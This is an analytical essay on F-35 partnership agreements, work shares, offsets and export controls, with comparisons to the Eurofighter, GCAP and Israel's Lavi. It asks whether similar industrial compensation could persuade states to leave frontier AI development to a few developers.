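# F-35 work shares and defence offsets as payment for not building your own, and whether the method could work for frontier AI

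## The bargain: industrial work in place of a national project

A government that buys an advanced weapon abroad often also wants orders for its own factories, maintenance contracts, technology or investment, so that part of the money comes back and part of its arms industry stays in business. Some of the largest examples are fighter aircraft deals. Firms in allied countries make parts for the American F-35, which their own air forces fly, and many other arms sales formally oblige the seller to place business in the buying country. Either way, the buyer gets a foreign product and some local work instead of a product it might have built itself. Whether states would accept a similar bargain for leaving the most powerful AI systems to others is an open question, and fighter deals are one of the few sources of evidence.

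### Why governments want their own fighter, and why few have one

The main attraction of owning a design is control over which weapons the aircraft carries, when it gets upgrades and who else may buy it. A government that flies another country's design has to negotiate these things. Britain has done better than most. It has a policy of "freedom of action", meaning that it can use its F-35s whenever and wherever it chooses, and it has built four of the five facilities the policy requires, according to *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025) by the National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog. But the auditors also found that Britain wanted two British-developed missiles, Spear 3 and Meteor, on the aircraft by December 2024 and now expects both in full service in the early 2030s. Slow suppliers and the ministry's own contracts caused part of the delay, and the rest came from the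 low priority that the global programme, run from Washington, gave to Meteor.

Governments also care about jobs, though they tend to care about some more than others. A plant that machines parts to another company's drawings employs people without teaching them to design an aircraft, and a design team with nothing to design for twenty years retires or leaves. The owner of a design can also export it, while the F-35's foreign partners have a weaker claim to export income. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), an early study by the audit office of the US Congress, listed potential levies on aircraft sold to later buyers, but the final terms were still to be negotiated.

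Politics has lately pushed in the same direction. An editorial in the aviation magazine FlightGlobal argued that a project of the F-35's scale would be "all but inconceivable" today, because governments increasingly prize domestic technology. As evidence, it cited President Trump's threat of tariffs against eight European countries, six of them F-35 buyers, that opposed his aim of acquiring Greenland.

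But a country that designs its own fighter must pay to develop it. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2022) put research and development for the F-35 at about $70 billion. A designer pays that kind of sum once, so the cost per aircraft depends on how many are built. Spread over the roughly 3,600 F-35s that the United States and its allies now plan to buy, it comes to about $19 million per aircraft. Spread over 100 aircraft, it would come to $700 million each, while the finished jet sells for about $100 million, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes biggest-ever F-35 deal*. A small country would attempt something more modest, but even a tenth of the F-35's development cost would add $70 million to each of 100 aircraft. Estimates also tend to grow, and a country building alone pays the whole increase. GAO recorded a rise from $21.2 billion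 to $33.1 billion in the expected cost of the F-35's main development phase between 1996 and 2003.

Rich countries therefore share the cost as well. Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter together under the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). Kington (2026) reported in *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet* that they awarded a £4.6 billion development contract in July 2026. The contract pays for 18 months of design and engineering but no production aircraft, according to a Ukrainian news report, 24tv.ua's *Великобритания, Италия и Япония выделили 4,6 миллиарда фунтов на истребитель шестого поколения*. The report adds that Britain has set aside £8.6 billion for GCAP over four years. The aircraft should enter service in 2035.

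### The vocabulary of the deals

An *indigenous programme* is a state's project to design and build a system itself, under its own control. South Korea's KF-21 fighter is one, although Indonesia has had a troubled role in it.

In a *joint programme*, several states pay for one design and divide the work. In GCAP, for example, three governments work through a company called Edgewing. BAE Systems, Leonardo and a Japanese firm own Edgewing equally, and it will keep authority over the design for the aircraft's whole life, according to Airforce Technology's *Edgewing opens Turin hub for GCAP fighter programme*. For a participant, an equal share in the design authority is much closer to having a national fighter than a supplier's contract is.

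*Work share* is the part of a joint programme's design, production or maintenance that one country's firms do. British firms make at least 15% of each F-35 by value, though Britain is buying under 5% of the aircraft. The National Audit Office counts £22 billion of contracts so far.

An *offset* is an obligation on a foreign arms seller to place work, investment or technology in the buying country. When South Korea bought the F-35, it sought technology from the aircraft that could help with its own fighter. The US government approved 21 technologies and refused four, according to the Congressional Research Service. The case is a warning, because the compensation supported a national programme instead of replacing it.

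A *partner* in the F-35 programme, such as the Netherlands, helped to fund development and has staff in the programme office. The Netherlands pledged $800 million towards development. A *customer*, such as Japan, only buys aircraft. Japan buys them through Foreign Military Sales, the US government's standard channel for arms exports. Customers can still get work, and Japan has one of the F-35's three final assembly lines, in Nagoya.

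### The F-35 in late 2026

The F-35 Lightning II grew out of the Joint Strike Fighter programme of the 1990s, which aimed to replace several ageing American types with one family of stealth aircraft. Lockheed Martin won the development contract in October 2001. The F-35 has one version for ordinary runways, one that can land vertically and one for aircraft carriers. Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Australia, Norway, Denmark and Canada joined the United States as partners. The Pentagon wanted them to cover some of the cost and help start export sales. According to the Congressional Research Service, the allies saw an affordable way to get a modern strike fighter, gain knowledge of stealth and win contracts for their firms. Those firms are not guaranteed a share of the work and generally compete for contracts under a rule the programme calls "best value". The United States expelled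 Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system, so recent lists of "eight partners" include the United States and leave out Turkey.

Lockheed Martin's *About the F-35* lists twelve more countries that have since signed up as customers: Israel, Japan, South Korea, Belgium, Poland, Singapore, Finland, Switzerland, Germany, the Czech Republic, Greece and Romania. Saudi Arabia may follow, since Washington has approved a $24.3 billion sale of 48 aircraft, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon, Lockheed announce agreement for 850 F-35 jets over 10 years*.

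Airforce Technology reported that the fleet had passed 1,375 aircraft by late October 2026, and Lockheed Martin's *F-35 in Action* page now lists more than 1,400 deliveries. Production runs at 156 a year, including exports, but deliveries can differ from that rate. McDonald reported in *Lockheed Martin delivers record number of F-35s in 2025, surpasses 2021 total* that the company delivered a record 191 in 2025. A proposed ten-year framework for 850 more American aircraft would keep production at 156 a year, but the Pentagon and the company have not yet turned it into a contract.

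*F-35 Lightning II Fast Facts* (Lockheed Martin, 2026) lists planned purchases that add up to 2,456 aircraft for the United States, 593 for the seven remaining foreign partners and 573 for the twelve customers. The customers thus plan to buy almost as many as the foreign partners do. A government can evidently get the fighter without joining the programme that designed it, which complicates any claim that the partners refrain from building their own fighters in return for work share.

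### What the same bargain would mean for AI

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers build them with *compute*, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. The finished product is a set of *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who holds the weights can copy them at almost no cost, which is impossible with a fighter jet.

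Some states might be asked not to develop frontier AI themselves, because each additional developer is another place where weights could leak or an accident could begin, and because developers who fear being overtaken have less time for safety tests. Limits on development would also be easier to enforce on three projects than on thirty. The request is contestable, since having fewer developers gives more power to those that remain. A state that agreed would be giving up control over something its economy and armed forces may come to depend on, and it would reasonably want something in return. One possible offer is access to the shared product, along with some of the work of producing it.

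### When a state should accept

The choice comes down to simple accounting. For a state that joins somebody else's programme:

Value of joining = V + W − C − (p × L)

V is what the product is worth to the state. W is the net value of the work its firms receive, which is smaller than the value of their contracts because most of the engineers and machines would otherwise have been doing something else. C is the state's contribution, which here includes everything it pays for development and purchase. The cut-off risk, p, is the chance that the lead country later withdraws the product, the work or both, and L is the loss if that happens. L can be large, because by then the state has spent its money and may have no design teams left.

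For a state that builds its own:

Value of building = (q × U) − K

Here q is the project's chance of success, U the value of a national system that works, and K its cost. U may well exceed V, because a national system brings control and export rights. The state should accept the offer if joining is worth more than building.

Suppose a state can join a shared programme or build its own system, with invented figures in billions of any currency. The shared product is worth 40 to the state, its share of the work is worth 3, and it contributes 20. There is a 10% risk of a cut-off that would lose it 30, which is an expected loss of 3. Joining is therefore worth 40 + 3 − 20 − 3 = 20. A national system would cost 25 and be worth 60 if it worked, but it has only an even chance of working. Building is therefore worth 0.5 × 60 − 25 = 5, so the state joins.

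The work hardly affected this result. Without it, joining is still worth 17, compared with 5 for building. Trust in the lead country and competence at home matter more. If the state put the risk of a cut-off at 60%, joining would be worth 5, the same as building. If the state's own project had an 80% chance of success, building would be worth 23, and the lead country would have to raise the value of the work from 3 to over 6 to keep the state in. Work share can change the decision only for states that value the two options about equally, and those are states with a fairly credible project of their own.

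Most governments have a third choice, to buy the product as a customer. Suppose buying costs 22 in all, carries the same cut-off risk (valued at 3) and brings no work. It is then worth 40 − 22 − 3 = 15. In this example joining is worth 5 more than buying, and 3 of that comes from the work. The work helps explain why the state became a partner instead of a customer, but the state had no reason to build in either case.

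The sums treat a one-in-ten chance of losing 30 as equivalent to a certain loss of 3, but a defence ministry may fear the gamble much more than the certain loss. The state also cannot estimate p with any confidence, because a future government of another country would decide whether to cut it off.

### Promising, deciding and giving in

A state may have no fighter project because it promised not to build a fighter, decided that buying was cheaper, or cancelled a project under pressure. These cases look much the same from outside, but they have very different value to whoever is offering industrial work in exchange.

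A promise not to build is made to someone else, and it matters most when the state's own interests change. The hypothetical state above would want to leave once its chance of success rose to 80%, which is exactly when a promise is supposed to keep it in. That requires agreed terms, a way to check that they are kept, and a penalty for breaking them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, is the familiar example.

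A state that buys aircraft because buying is cheaper than building has made no commitment against building its own later. Britain and Italy paid into the F-35 as partners and still plan to buy 138 and 115 of them, but that has not stopped them from also paying for GCAP. If a government would have bought the foreign aircraft anyway, a work share does nothing to keep it from building its own.

A project is cancelled under pressure when a state has started work and would have continued if another government had not made continuing less attractive, for example by withholding parts and technology or by offering something better. Washington refused South Korea four technologies for its fighter, which made the aircraft harder to build, but South Korea went ahead. Had it stopped, engineers would have been out of work and money would already have been spent, and any compensation would have had to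 cover these losses. A state that gives up a project it has started is likely to ask for much more than one that never had a project.

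## How the F-35 partnership shares out cost, access and work

Partner governments pay into the F-35 under agreements with the Pentagon, but their firms get work from Lockheed Martin and its larger suppliers. No formula ties the payments to the work, so in principle a country could pay for years and win almost no work. Partner governments have worked hard to prevent this.

### From memorandum to contract

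The agreements are memoranda of understanding, in which defence ministries settle a programme's aims, management and costs. Each phase has its own memorandum, and joining one phase gave a country no right to join the next. In the first phase of the Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) programme, from 1997 to 2001, Boeing and Lockheed Martin built rival demonstration aircraft, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *The phases of the JSF programme*. Britain had signed up for that phase in December 1995 and promised $200 million towards it.

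The main development phase began in late 2001. A framework memorandum set the common terms, and each partner negotiated a supplement with the Pentagon. Together these fixed what the country would pay and what it would get. The governments also exchanged formal letters on matters that the memoranda left out, such as several partners' wish to maintain their aircraft at home. No partner promised to buy the aircraft, and the head of Lockheed Martin's F-35 programme later told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that countries were joining only its development.

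In 2006 and 2007 the nine states signed a separate agreement on production, maintenance and later upgrades, which runs until 2052. Britain's procurement minister signed only after Washington gave him assurances on technology transfer, FlightGlobal reported. The agreement dropped the levels of partnership used during development. All nine signed the same text, and each pays a share of the common costs based on how many aircraft it plans to buy, according to the Congressional Research Service. Warwick reported in FlightGlobal in 2006 that the eight foreign partners planned to buy 710 aircraft but that signing would not commit them to buying any. The partners could also revise their numbers later, and their joint board, the JSF Executive Steering Board, did so in *Decision Memorandum # 5* (2008).

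A partner commits to buying aircraft only at the contract stage. Law Insider's *Common use of CONTRACTING PROVISIONS Clause in Contracts* reproduces the contracting section of a JSF memorandum, evidently the production agreement, which sets out roughly the following procedure. Each partner sends the programme office a request for the aircraft and services it wants. The office merges the requests as far as it can, and the Pentagon usually negotiates with the manufacturer on everyone's behalf. The partner then has ten working days to approve the sum it will owe. If the factories cannot meet every request, all partners come before outside customers, and priority among partners normally follows what each country contributed to development, even though the partnership levels have gone.

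The resulting contracts cover many countries at once. In September 2025, the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin finalised one covering 296 aircraft for American forces, partners and customers (Jennings, *US DoD, Lockheed Martin finalise contract for nearly 300 F-35s*).

### Three levels of partner

During development, a country's payment decided its standing. GAO set out the position in 2003, when it expected the phase to cost $33.1 billion:

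| Country | Level | Cash contribution ($ million) | Share of development cost | Planned purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | I | 2,056 | 6.2% | 150 |
| Italy | II | 1,028 | 3.1% | 131 |
| Netherlands | II | 800 | 2.4% | 85 |
| Turkey | III | 175 | 0.5% | 100 |
| Australia | III | 144 | 0.4% | 100 |
| Norway | III | 122 | 0.4% | 48 |
| Denmark | III | 110 | 0.3% | 48 |
| Canada | III | 100 | 0.3% | 60 |
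| All foreign partners | | 4,535 | 13.7% | 722 |
| United States | | 28,565 | 86.3% | 2,443 |

The table includes only cash, but some partners also contributed in kind. Denmark contributed $125 million in total, of which $15 million was the use of an F-16 for flight tests and of some NATO command equipment for a study.

The Pentagon wanted a Level I partner to pay about 10% of development costs, a Level II partner 5% and a Level III partner 1% to 2%, but none of the eight partners met its target. Britain, which signed first, did not have the money for 10%. The Pentagon accepted less from Britain in return for concessions on the sale of aircraft to third countries and on the disposal of project equipment. It then lowered the other countries' targets in proportion.

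Entry was therefore cheap for most partners. Canada joined a $33 billion project for $100 million in cash and $50 million in kind, a small fraction of what even a modest fighter of its own would have cost. This makes it hard to read the scheme as compensation for giving up a national project, at least for the five Level III countries, which were paying relatively little to join another country's programme.

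### What the money bought

The most tangible benefit for partners was having staff in the programme office. Britain had ten, including the deputy director of the systems engineering team. Italy had five, the Netherlands three, and each Level III country one, who also served as its national representative. They could use a shared database of most of the programme's unclassified documents, and GAO found that a partner's level made little difference to what its staff could see. Some files were open only to Americans, and Lockheed Martin kept a separate database with tighter limits on access.

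The right to use the data was narrower than the right to read it, and it did depend on a partner's level. Britain could use the data to design, build and support any version of the F-35. Italy's defence ministry could do so for the conventional version and the one that lands vertically. The Netherlands had rights for the conventional version and for the F-16s it already flew. Level III partners could use the data only for their part in the development project. According to GAO's summary, none of these rights covered a new national fighter. A partner that wanted to build one could employ engineers who had worked on the F-35, but it had no general licence to reuse the programme's designs.

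Britain also took part in the trade-offs between cost and performance, got its military needs into the requirements document and joined in the final choice between Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Level III partners had no direct vote on requirements. All partners sat on an executive committee that reviewed progress and settled disputes.

The financial benefits came later. When Washington sells a weapon abroad, it can add a charge to recover part of what it spent on development. It waived this charge in full for Britain, Italy and the Netherlands and agreed to consider a waiver for the other partners. The partners also expected to share a levy on sales to later buyers, divided according to what each had contributed to development. That levy seems to have survived the negotiations still open in 2003. DSCA, the Pentagon agency that runs arms exports, has since revised a special charge on F-35 sales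 for development that the partners funded, in its *Request to update Nonrecurring Cost Charge for F-35 A/B/C Aircraft and Engines*.

Israel and Singapore chose something in between. Each paid about $50 million to become a "security cooperation participant", without staff in the program office. In exchange, they got studies of whether the aircraft could meet their needs and carry their own equipment, the opportunity to request a version of it, and some priority in delivery.

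### How a firm wins an order

The production agreement bars partners from demanding work as a condition of taking part. A Canadian official quoted the clause in testimony on openparliament.ca, under which no participant may impose a requirement "for work sharing or other industrial or commercial compensation". Firms can still make their own arrangements with F-35 contractors for other work, according to a further exchange on openparliament.ca. Governments get a chance for their firms to compete under the "best value" rule.

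In practice the Pentagon left the competition to Lockheed Martin. According to GAO's account of the development phase, Lockheed Martin first sent engineers and business staff to the partner countries to judge what local firms could do. When a package of work came up, Lockheed Martin or one of its major suppliers invited qualified firms to bid, and an American company needed export permission before it could show a foreign bidder controlled technical data. Lockheed Martin then picked the winner on cost, schedule, technical approach and the effect on the aircraft's weight and performance. It told GAO that nationality played no part. The winning firm signed a contract with Lockheed Martin or with the supplier above it, and its government was not a party to it.

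A government whose firms lost bids could ask why. Some learned that their companies had bid far above the competitive range, and received advice on how to do better next time. Pentagon officials described their department as a "court of appeals" for these complaints.

The Pentagon could also influence Lockheed Martin through the company's profit. The development contract guaranteed no fee but offered an award fee of up to almost $2.5 billion, about 15% of the contract's value. Every few months, the programme office decided how much of it the company had earned. Most of the criteria concerned cost, management and technical progress, but for November 2002 to April 2003 the office announced that it would also assess how Lockheed Martin treated partner firms. The company had to keep partners informed of coming contracts, press its major suppliers to consider partner firms, and obtain export permissions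 in time for them to bid.

These criteria rewarded Lockheed Martin for giving foreign firms a chance to win work, so the company could earn its full fee for a period in which a country won none. GAO also found that the programme office had never checked whether the competition was producing competitive results, so there was little evidence at that stage that best value saved money.

### Where competition gave way

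Partner governments liked competition in principle, but several told GAO that they would struggle to keep political support at home unless their firms won contracts worth roughly as much as their country's contribution or more. Most had some leverage, because a clause in their supplements let them leave the development phase if they were unhappy with their industrial participation.

Lockheed Martin therefore made promises that the Pentagon would not. It signed agreements with some governments and suppliers that listed the contracts their firms could bid for and what these might be worth. In at least one case it promised a foreign contractor specific work, enough to cover a major part of what the contractor's country expected to get back. Pentagon officials said they did not know exactly what the agreements contained, although they had supported them during the negotiations. They conceded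 that the agreements departed from the competitive approach and hoped that such agreements would not become widespread.

Lockheed Martin also sometimes gave work without competition to "heritage" suppliers it had worked with for years. The company expected that it might have to fall back on traditional work sharing in countries with small aerospace industries once production began. The production agreement also lets a partner name a contractor or subcontractor in its own procurement request if the partner pays any extra cost.

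Partners also made deals among themselves. The Netherlands Court of Audit recounts that in February 2007 Italy, the Netherlands and Norway agreed to help each other win particular contracts. Italy wanted to assemble the aircraft that European countries ordered, and the Netherlands wanted to maintain the engines. Both got much of what they wanted, though Norway left the pact in 2013. When Canada wavered over buying the F-35, Lockheed Martin warned that Canadian firms would lose work if the country withdrew as a customer, which suggests that firms did not keep their contracts purely on merit.

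Best value entitled the partners only to a chance to bid. It does not fully describe how all the contracts were won, because a government with aircraft to order had influence over the work whether or not the memorandum gave it any.

### The Eurofighter alternative

The usual European practice is *juste retour*, under which each country's firms receive work in proportion to what the country pays or orders. The standard example among fighters is the Eurofighter Typhoon. In the late 1990s its four partner countries planned to buy 620 aircraft, with 232 for Britain, 180 for Germany, 121 for Italy and 87 for Spain. They divided production in proportion to these orders, so Britain received about 37% of the work, Germany 29%, Italy 20% and Spain 14%.

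The rule adds to costs. Each of the four Typhoon countries has its own final assembly line, while the F-35 has three lines for almost six times as many planned aircraft. Italy makes the Typhoon's left wing and Spain the right. The rule also affects how many aircraft governments order. After the Cold War, Germany cut its planned purchase from 250 to 140, which would have left it with about a quarter of the work. It eventually settled on 180 and kept nearly 30%.

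GAO cited earlier reviews of two programmes involving the United States in which work shares had also caused cost problems. European firms that built parts of the F-16 under fixed work shares had charged more than American suppliers would have. An air defence system that the United States was developing with Germany and Italy had run into cost and schedule trouble because the partners put work shares ahead of efficiency.

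Juste retour, however, lets a minister tell parliament in advance how much work the country will receive, and GAO acknowledged that the recipients gain technology along with the contracts. Under best value, governments give up that certainty for a lower price, which suits the largest buyer best.

### Britain's 6% and its 15%

Britain shows how far the two rules can diverge. It put $2.056 billion into a development phase that GAO expected to cost $33.1 billion:

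2.056 ÷ 33.1 = 6.2%

British industry usually gets credit for about 15% of each aircraft, nearly two and a half times that share. This is also about four times Britain's share of planned orders, since its 138 aircraft are about 3.8% of the roughly 3,600 that all countries now plan to buy. Under a strict Eurofighter rule, Britain would have to order more than 540 to earn 15% of the production work. Work shares cannot add up to more than 100%, so some other buyers must have less work than that rule would give them.

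But the two percentages measure different things. The 6.2% is a share of a one-off development budget that taxpayers funded. The 15%, a minimum according to Britain's National Audit Office, is a share of the value of each aircraft, and it brings in sales for as long as production lasts. If an aircraft costs about $100 million and factories build 156 a year, 15% is about $2.3 billion in annual sales. That is more than Britain's entire development contribution, although most of the money goes on wages and materials rather than profit.

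A share by value also doesn't show where the work takes place. Rolls-Royce is a British company, but its Indianapolis factory builds the fan and other parts that let one version of the F-35 land vertically, according to the Congressional Research Service. Britain gets credit for that work only if the count goes by the company's nationality rather than the factory's location. Only the vertical-landing version has this equipment, so the British share must vary between versions. A contract's value also includes whatever the supplier buys from others. If BAE Systems pays an Australian firm to make a component, the component's price may appear in both the British and Australian totals.

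The 15% is therefore best read as a rough measure of the business that passes through British companies. It is a poor guide to how many jobs there are in Britain, and it doesn't show who controls the design.

### The work in four countries

Britain has the most demanding work of any foreign partner. BAE Systems builds the rear fuselage and tail, and supplies the electronic warfare system. A briefing from NDIA (2011), an American defence industry association, lists the rear fuselage and tails alongside the fuel system, crew escape, life support and a British support centre, which suggests that BAE did much more than make parts to order. In 2001 Rolls-Royce won a contract worth $1 billion over ten years to design and develop parts of the vertical-landing system. Few other partner firms had design work on this scale.

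Britain did not get a final assembly line, though BAE wanted one and an independent review endorsed the company's estimate of the economic benefits. The defence ministry had concluded in 2005 that there was "no fundamental defense requirement" for a line, according to AIN's *JSF briefing soothes nerves partner nations* (2006).

Italy took the opposite view, and its government decided to build an assembly plant at Cameri, an air base near Milan. In July 2010, Lockheed Martin and the Italian firm Alenia signed an agreement to set it up. The plant opened in July 2013 and assembles aircraft for Italy and the Netherlands. Alenia also makes wings as a second source, alongside an existing manufacturer. The Italian government had wanted to assemble aircraft for European buyers generally, but when the Dutch auditors wrote their report, only Italy and the Netherlands had chosen Cameri.

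Dutch firms make smaller parts. Fokker, for example, had an early contract to develop composite doors for the airframe. The Netherlands did better in maintenance. The F-35 programme office oversees a global maintenance system, which Lockheed Martin and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney are responsible for providing. Countries therefore compete to host its regional centres. In 2017 the office chose the Dutch air base at Woensdrecht for some engine maintenance and for the European parts distribution centre. Turkey was due to host Europe's main engine overhaul facility, but after it was expelled from the programme, that work went to Norway and the Netherlands.

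The Dutch government also asked its firms to share the bill. It calculated that taking part in development would cost it an extra €157 million, of which two ministries would pay €26 million each. The companies must cover the remaining amount, about €105 million, by handing over a percentage of their F-35 turnover every year from 2002 to 2052, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Cofinancing agreement between the Dutch state and Dutch aerospace companies*.

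Australian firms work mostly further down the supply chain. Northrop Grumman, which builds the centre fuselage, lined up second-source suppliers in Australia and four other partner countries, Warwick reported. The Melbourne firm Marand makes vertical tails for BAE, so part of Australia's work comes through Britain. Australia also hosts regional maintenance, and BAE's local subsidiary services F-35 airframes at Williamtown, north of Sydney. That work should continue for as long as air forces in the region fly the aircraft, which will be well after tail production ends.

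### What export licences kept back

American export law limited partner firms' access to the most interesting work. A US company needs government permission to give a foreign firm controlled technical data, even if the firm wants it only to prepare a bid. The first phase of the programme required more than 400 permissions and amendments, and officials expected the development phase to need over 1,000. Lockheed Martin's licensing staff were so busy with urgent cases that they could plan only three months ahead.

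Lockheed Martin told GAO that it had never excluded a foreign firm from a competition because of licensing, though it worried that this could happen. One partner government said that it already had. It said that some American companies did not want the paperwork that came with a foreign bidder, and that some firms from its own country could not get a licence before bidding closed. Both accounts could be true, because Lockheed Martin was describing its own competitions and its suppliers also awarded many contracts.

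To speed things up, the State Department approved a single "umbrella" permission in October 2002 that let American companies share certain unclassified data with more than 200 partner suppliers. Worries about liability delayed its use until March 2003, but officials then cleared the first agreement under it in four working days. The permission excluded classified information and sensitive unclassified data on stealth, radar and propulsion, which are among the technologies a country would most need to design a modern fighter. Firms that wanted such data had to use the slower procedure.

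Under the contracting terms that Law Insider reproduces, even suppliers that receive export-controlled information may use it only for purposes that the memorandum allows, and unsuccessful bidders may not use it at all once the competition is over. Much of the work also taught firms little about design. Lockheed Martin expected companies in countries with less developed aerospace industries to get mainly second-source manufacturing or "build-to-print" contracts, in which the supplier follows someone else's drawings.

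GAO's evidence on delays dates from 2003, and licensing may well work more smoothly now. But faster licensing would not remove the restriction on using the data, which matters more to a country considering building its own fighter.

### Who paid when costs rose

Each partner contributed a fixed sum to development. After a country signed, the United States could not raise that country's payment without its consent, and no clause required partners to share cost overruns. The expected cost of development rose by almost $12 billion between 1996 and 2003, and GAO noted that partners had not been required to add any money, despite changes to the programme's scope. Officials attributed the increases to the Pentagon's own decisions.

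Because Britain's payment was fixed, its share of the bill shrank as the bill grew. When Britain signed up in January 2001, its $2 billion was about 8% of the expected cost, which implies an estimate of around $25 billion. By 2003 the estimate had risen to $33.1 billion, and the same $2 billion was 6.2% of it. The United States had covered the difference, and Britain had kept all its privileges.

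Washington had some recourse if a partner refused to pay a share of the costs reasonably attributed to it. When negotiating the next agreement, the Pentagon could reduce the levies the country received, refuse to waive development charges or, at worst, shut the country out. Partners also had to pay for any special equipment that only they wanted.

Similar protection carried over into production. The Dutch contribution to the shared costs of production, maintenance and upgrades is capped at €359 million in 2006 prices, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *The Dutch financial contributions to the JSF programme*. The partners could raise the cap only by amending the agreement together, according to a Dutch document in Defense Industry Daily's *Dutch Close to Approving F-35 Production Participation*.

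The price of the aircraft has no ceiling, however, so partners remained exposed to rising costs. When costs rise, the Pentagon tends to ask Congress for more money, slow production or buy fewer aircraft. The last two can make each aircraft more expensive for everyone, and a small partner has little say in the decision. Delays also add costs. Operational testing should have begun in 2011 but started only in 2015, so the Netherlands had to pay to store test aircraft it had already bought. A partner can respond by ordering fewer aircraft. The Netherlands planned in 2003 to buy 85, but the Congressional Research Service listed 46 in 2022. Each aircraft a partner drops raises costs for the others, because the fixed costs of production are spread over fewer aircraft.

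## What governments gave up, and what they received for it

Most of the F-35's foreign partners had no fighter project to give up. Britain and Italy kept theirs, the Eurofighter Typhoon. A few governments have abandoned or compromised a combat aircraft of their own and received something in return. The best-known examples are Israel's Lavi, Japan's FS-X and Canada's Avro Arrow. In all three, the compensation probably influenced the government less than cost or American pressure did.

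### What the F-35 partners could have built

Britain had the best alternatives. When it joined the Joint Strike Fighter programme in December 1995, the Typhoon had been flying for more than a year and a half. British Aerospace, later BAE Systems, also made the Harrier, a jump jet that the US Marines flew. It spent much of the 1980s working on a supersonic successor, and one design, the P.1216, reached a full-size mock-up, but no government ordered a prototype. From 1986 Britain and the United States studied a replacement jointly. In 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress told the Marines to merge their Harrier replacement with the new Air Force and Navy fighter because three separate aircraft would cost too much. That left the Joint Strike Fighter as the only new jump jet with American funding that Britain could join.

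British Aerospace also worked on a stealth design, called Replica, between 1994 and 1999. The project cost about £20 million, less than 2% of what Britain later paid towards developing the F-35, and produced a full-size model for radar tests that never flew. Replica's main value may have been in helping Britain join the F-35 programme, since it showed Washington that Britain had some knowledge of stealth to contribute. The Future Offensive Air System, a separate effort to replace the Tornado bomber, had produced only studies when the defence ministry ended it in 2005.

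The ministry also considered a naval version of the Typhoon, French and American jets, and an updated Harrier for its aircraft carriers before it chose the Joint Strike Fighter in January 2001. The naval Typhoon was probably the closest to a domestic option, but it was only a design, and it would have needed a stronger airframe and different ships.

Italy was a partner in the Typhoon and had built a light attack jet, the AMX, with Brazil. Its navy flew Harriers and had no Italian replacement coming. Like Britain, Italy bought the F-35 as well as the Typhoon, and it continued to build both.

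The F-35 did not replace a Dutch fighter. The Dutch aircraft maker Fokker had not produced a fighter of its own design since the Second World War. It assembled American F-16s under licence, but its main business was airliners. Heavy losses on those airliners bankrupted it in March 1996, the year before the Netherlands joined the first phase of the Joint Strike Fighter. Another Dutch company, Stork, bought the profitable parts of the business, which later made F-35 components. When the government chose the F-35 in 2002, it had compared it only with other foreign aircraft, including the French Rafale and the Typhoon.

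Australia had been preparing a competition, Air 6000, to replace its F/A-18s and F-111s with up to 100 new aircraft. In June 2002 it announced that it would join the F-35 programme, and dropped the competition before the manufacturers had submitted formal bids. None of the likely candidates was Australian. The last fighter Australians had designed for themselves, the CA-15, flew in 1946 and never entered production. By dropping the competition, the government gave up bargaining power, because rival sellers would have had to compete for its order, probably with promises of local work.

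Norway and Denmark had no fighter projects either, and Canada had not had one since 1959. These countries were choosing among foreign aircraft, so the work that came with the F-35 could at most affect which one they bought.

### Free to build their own

The F-35 agreements don't seem to contain any promise not to build a competing fighter. GAO's 2003 account of the development agreements lists payments, data rights and voting rights, but no such promise. The closest restriction is the limit on reusing F-35 data, which doesn't stop a government from building a competing fighter with its own technology.

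Turkey started its own fighter project while it was still an F-35 partner. In December 2010 its defence procurement committee decided to begin designing a national fighter, and in January 2017 BAE Systems agreed to help with the design in a deal worth more than £100 million. When Washington expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme two and a half years later, it did not include the fighter project among its stated reasons. The aircraft, now called Kaan, first flew in February 2024 with American F110 engines. Washington still has leverage over the project because the engines need American export permission, not because of any F-35 agreement.

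Britain and Italy began developing a new fighter of their own while they were still buying F-35s. Britain launched the Tempest project in 2018, Italy joined in 2019, and in December 2022 the two merged their plans with Japan's to form the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP).

GCAP is well funded but still being designed, and it is some way from production. Edgewing received a £686 million contract in April 2026, before the large one in July, according to Airforce Technology's *Edgewing secures £4.6bn deal for next stage of GCAP fighter project* (2026). The July contract should last until about the end of 2027, and part of it pays for finishing the concept assessment. Britain's defence ministry counts 4,500 jobs and around 600 organisations in the programme. The British investment plan that funds GCAP also set aside £2.2 billion to expand the F-35 fleet.

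Britain came up with the money for GCAP on the day the project's cash was due to run out, as Kington (2026) reported in *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow*. Shephard's *GCAP remains bright spot in UK rearmament efforts as international prospects widen* described the funding as secure "for now". GCAP has gained from the collapse in June 2026 of its main European rival, a Franco-German fighter project, because countries looking for a programme to join have one fewer to choose from.

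The F-35 arguably delayed a European stealth fighter by a decade or so, though that is much less than a promise not to build one. Britain and Japan intend GCAP to replace the Typhoon and the F-2, not the F-35, and Britain's earlier studies of a stealthy bomber came to nothing while it was paying into the American programme. Without the F-35, Britain might have started something like Tempest around 2005 instead of 2018. But it had little money for a second fighter while it was still buying Typhoons, so the F-35 can't account for the whole delay.

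### Israel's Lavi

Israel announced the Lavi in February 1980 as a cheap ground-attack aircraft to replace its American A-4s and its own Kfirs. Its air force then insisted on something better than what it already flew, and by 1982 the Lavi had become a competitor to the F-16. DeLoughry (1990), an American air force officer, writes in *The United States and the LAVI* that Israel first expected to spend $750 million on development and $7 million on each aircraft. By 1983 the more ambitious design had raised the estimates to about $1.5 billion and $15.5 million.

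Israel relied on the United States for nearly all of this money. Countries normally have to spend American military aid in America, and successive administrations had refused to let Israel use it for research and development at home. In November 1983 Israel's supporters in Congress overrode that refusal with an amendment that set aside $300 million for Lavi work in the United States and $250 million for work in Israel. The House approved it four days after its introduction, without committee hearings. GAO's *Foreign Assistance* (1987) put total spending on the Lavi up to 1986 at $1,462.5 million, of which the United States had provided $1,330 million, or 91%. The United States could therefore end the programme by declining to pay, even though the design was indigenous.

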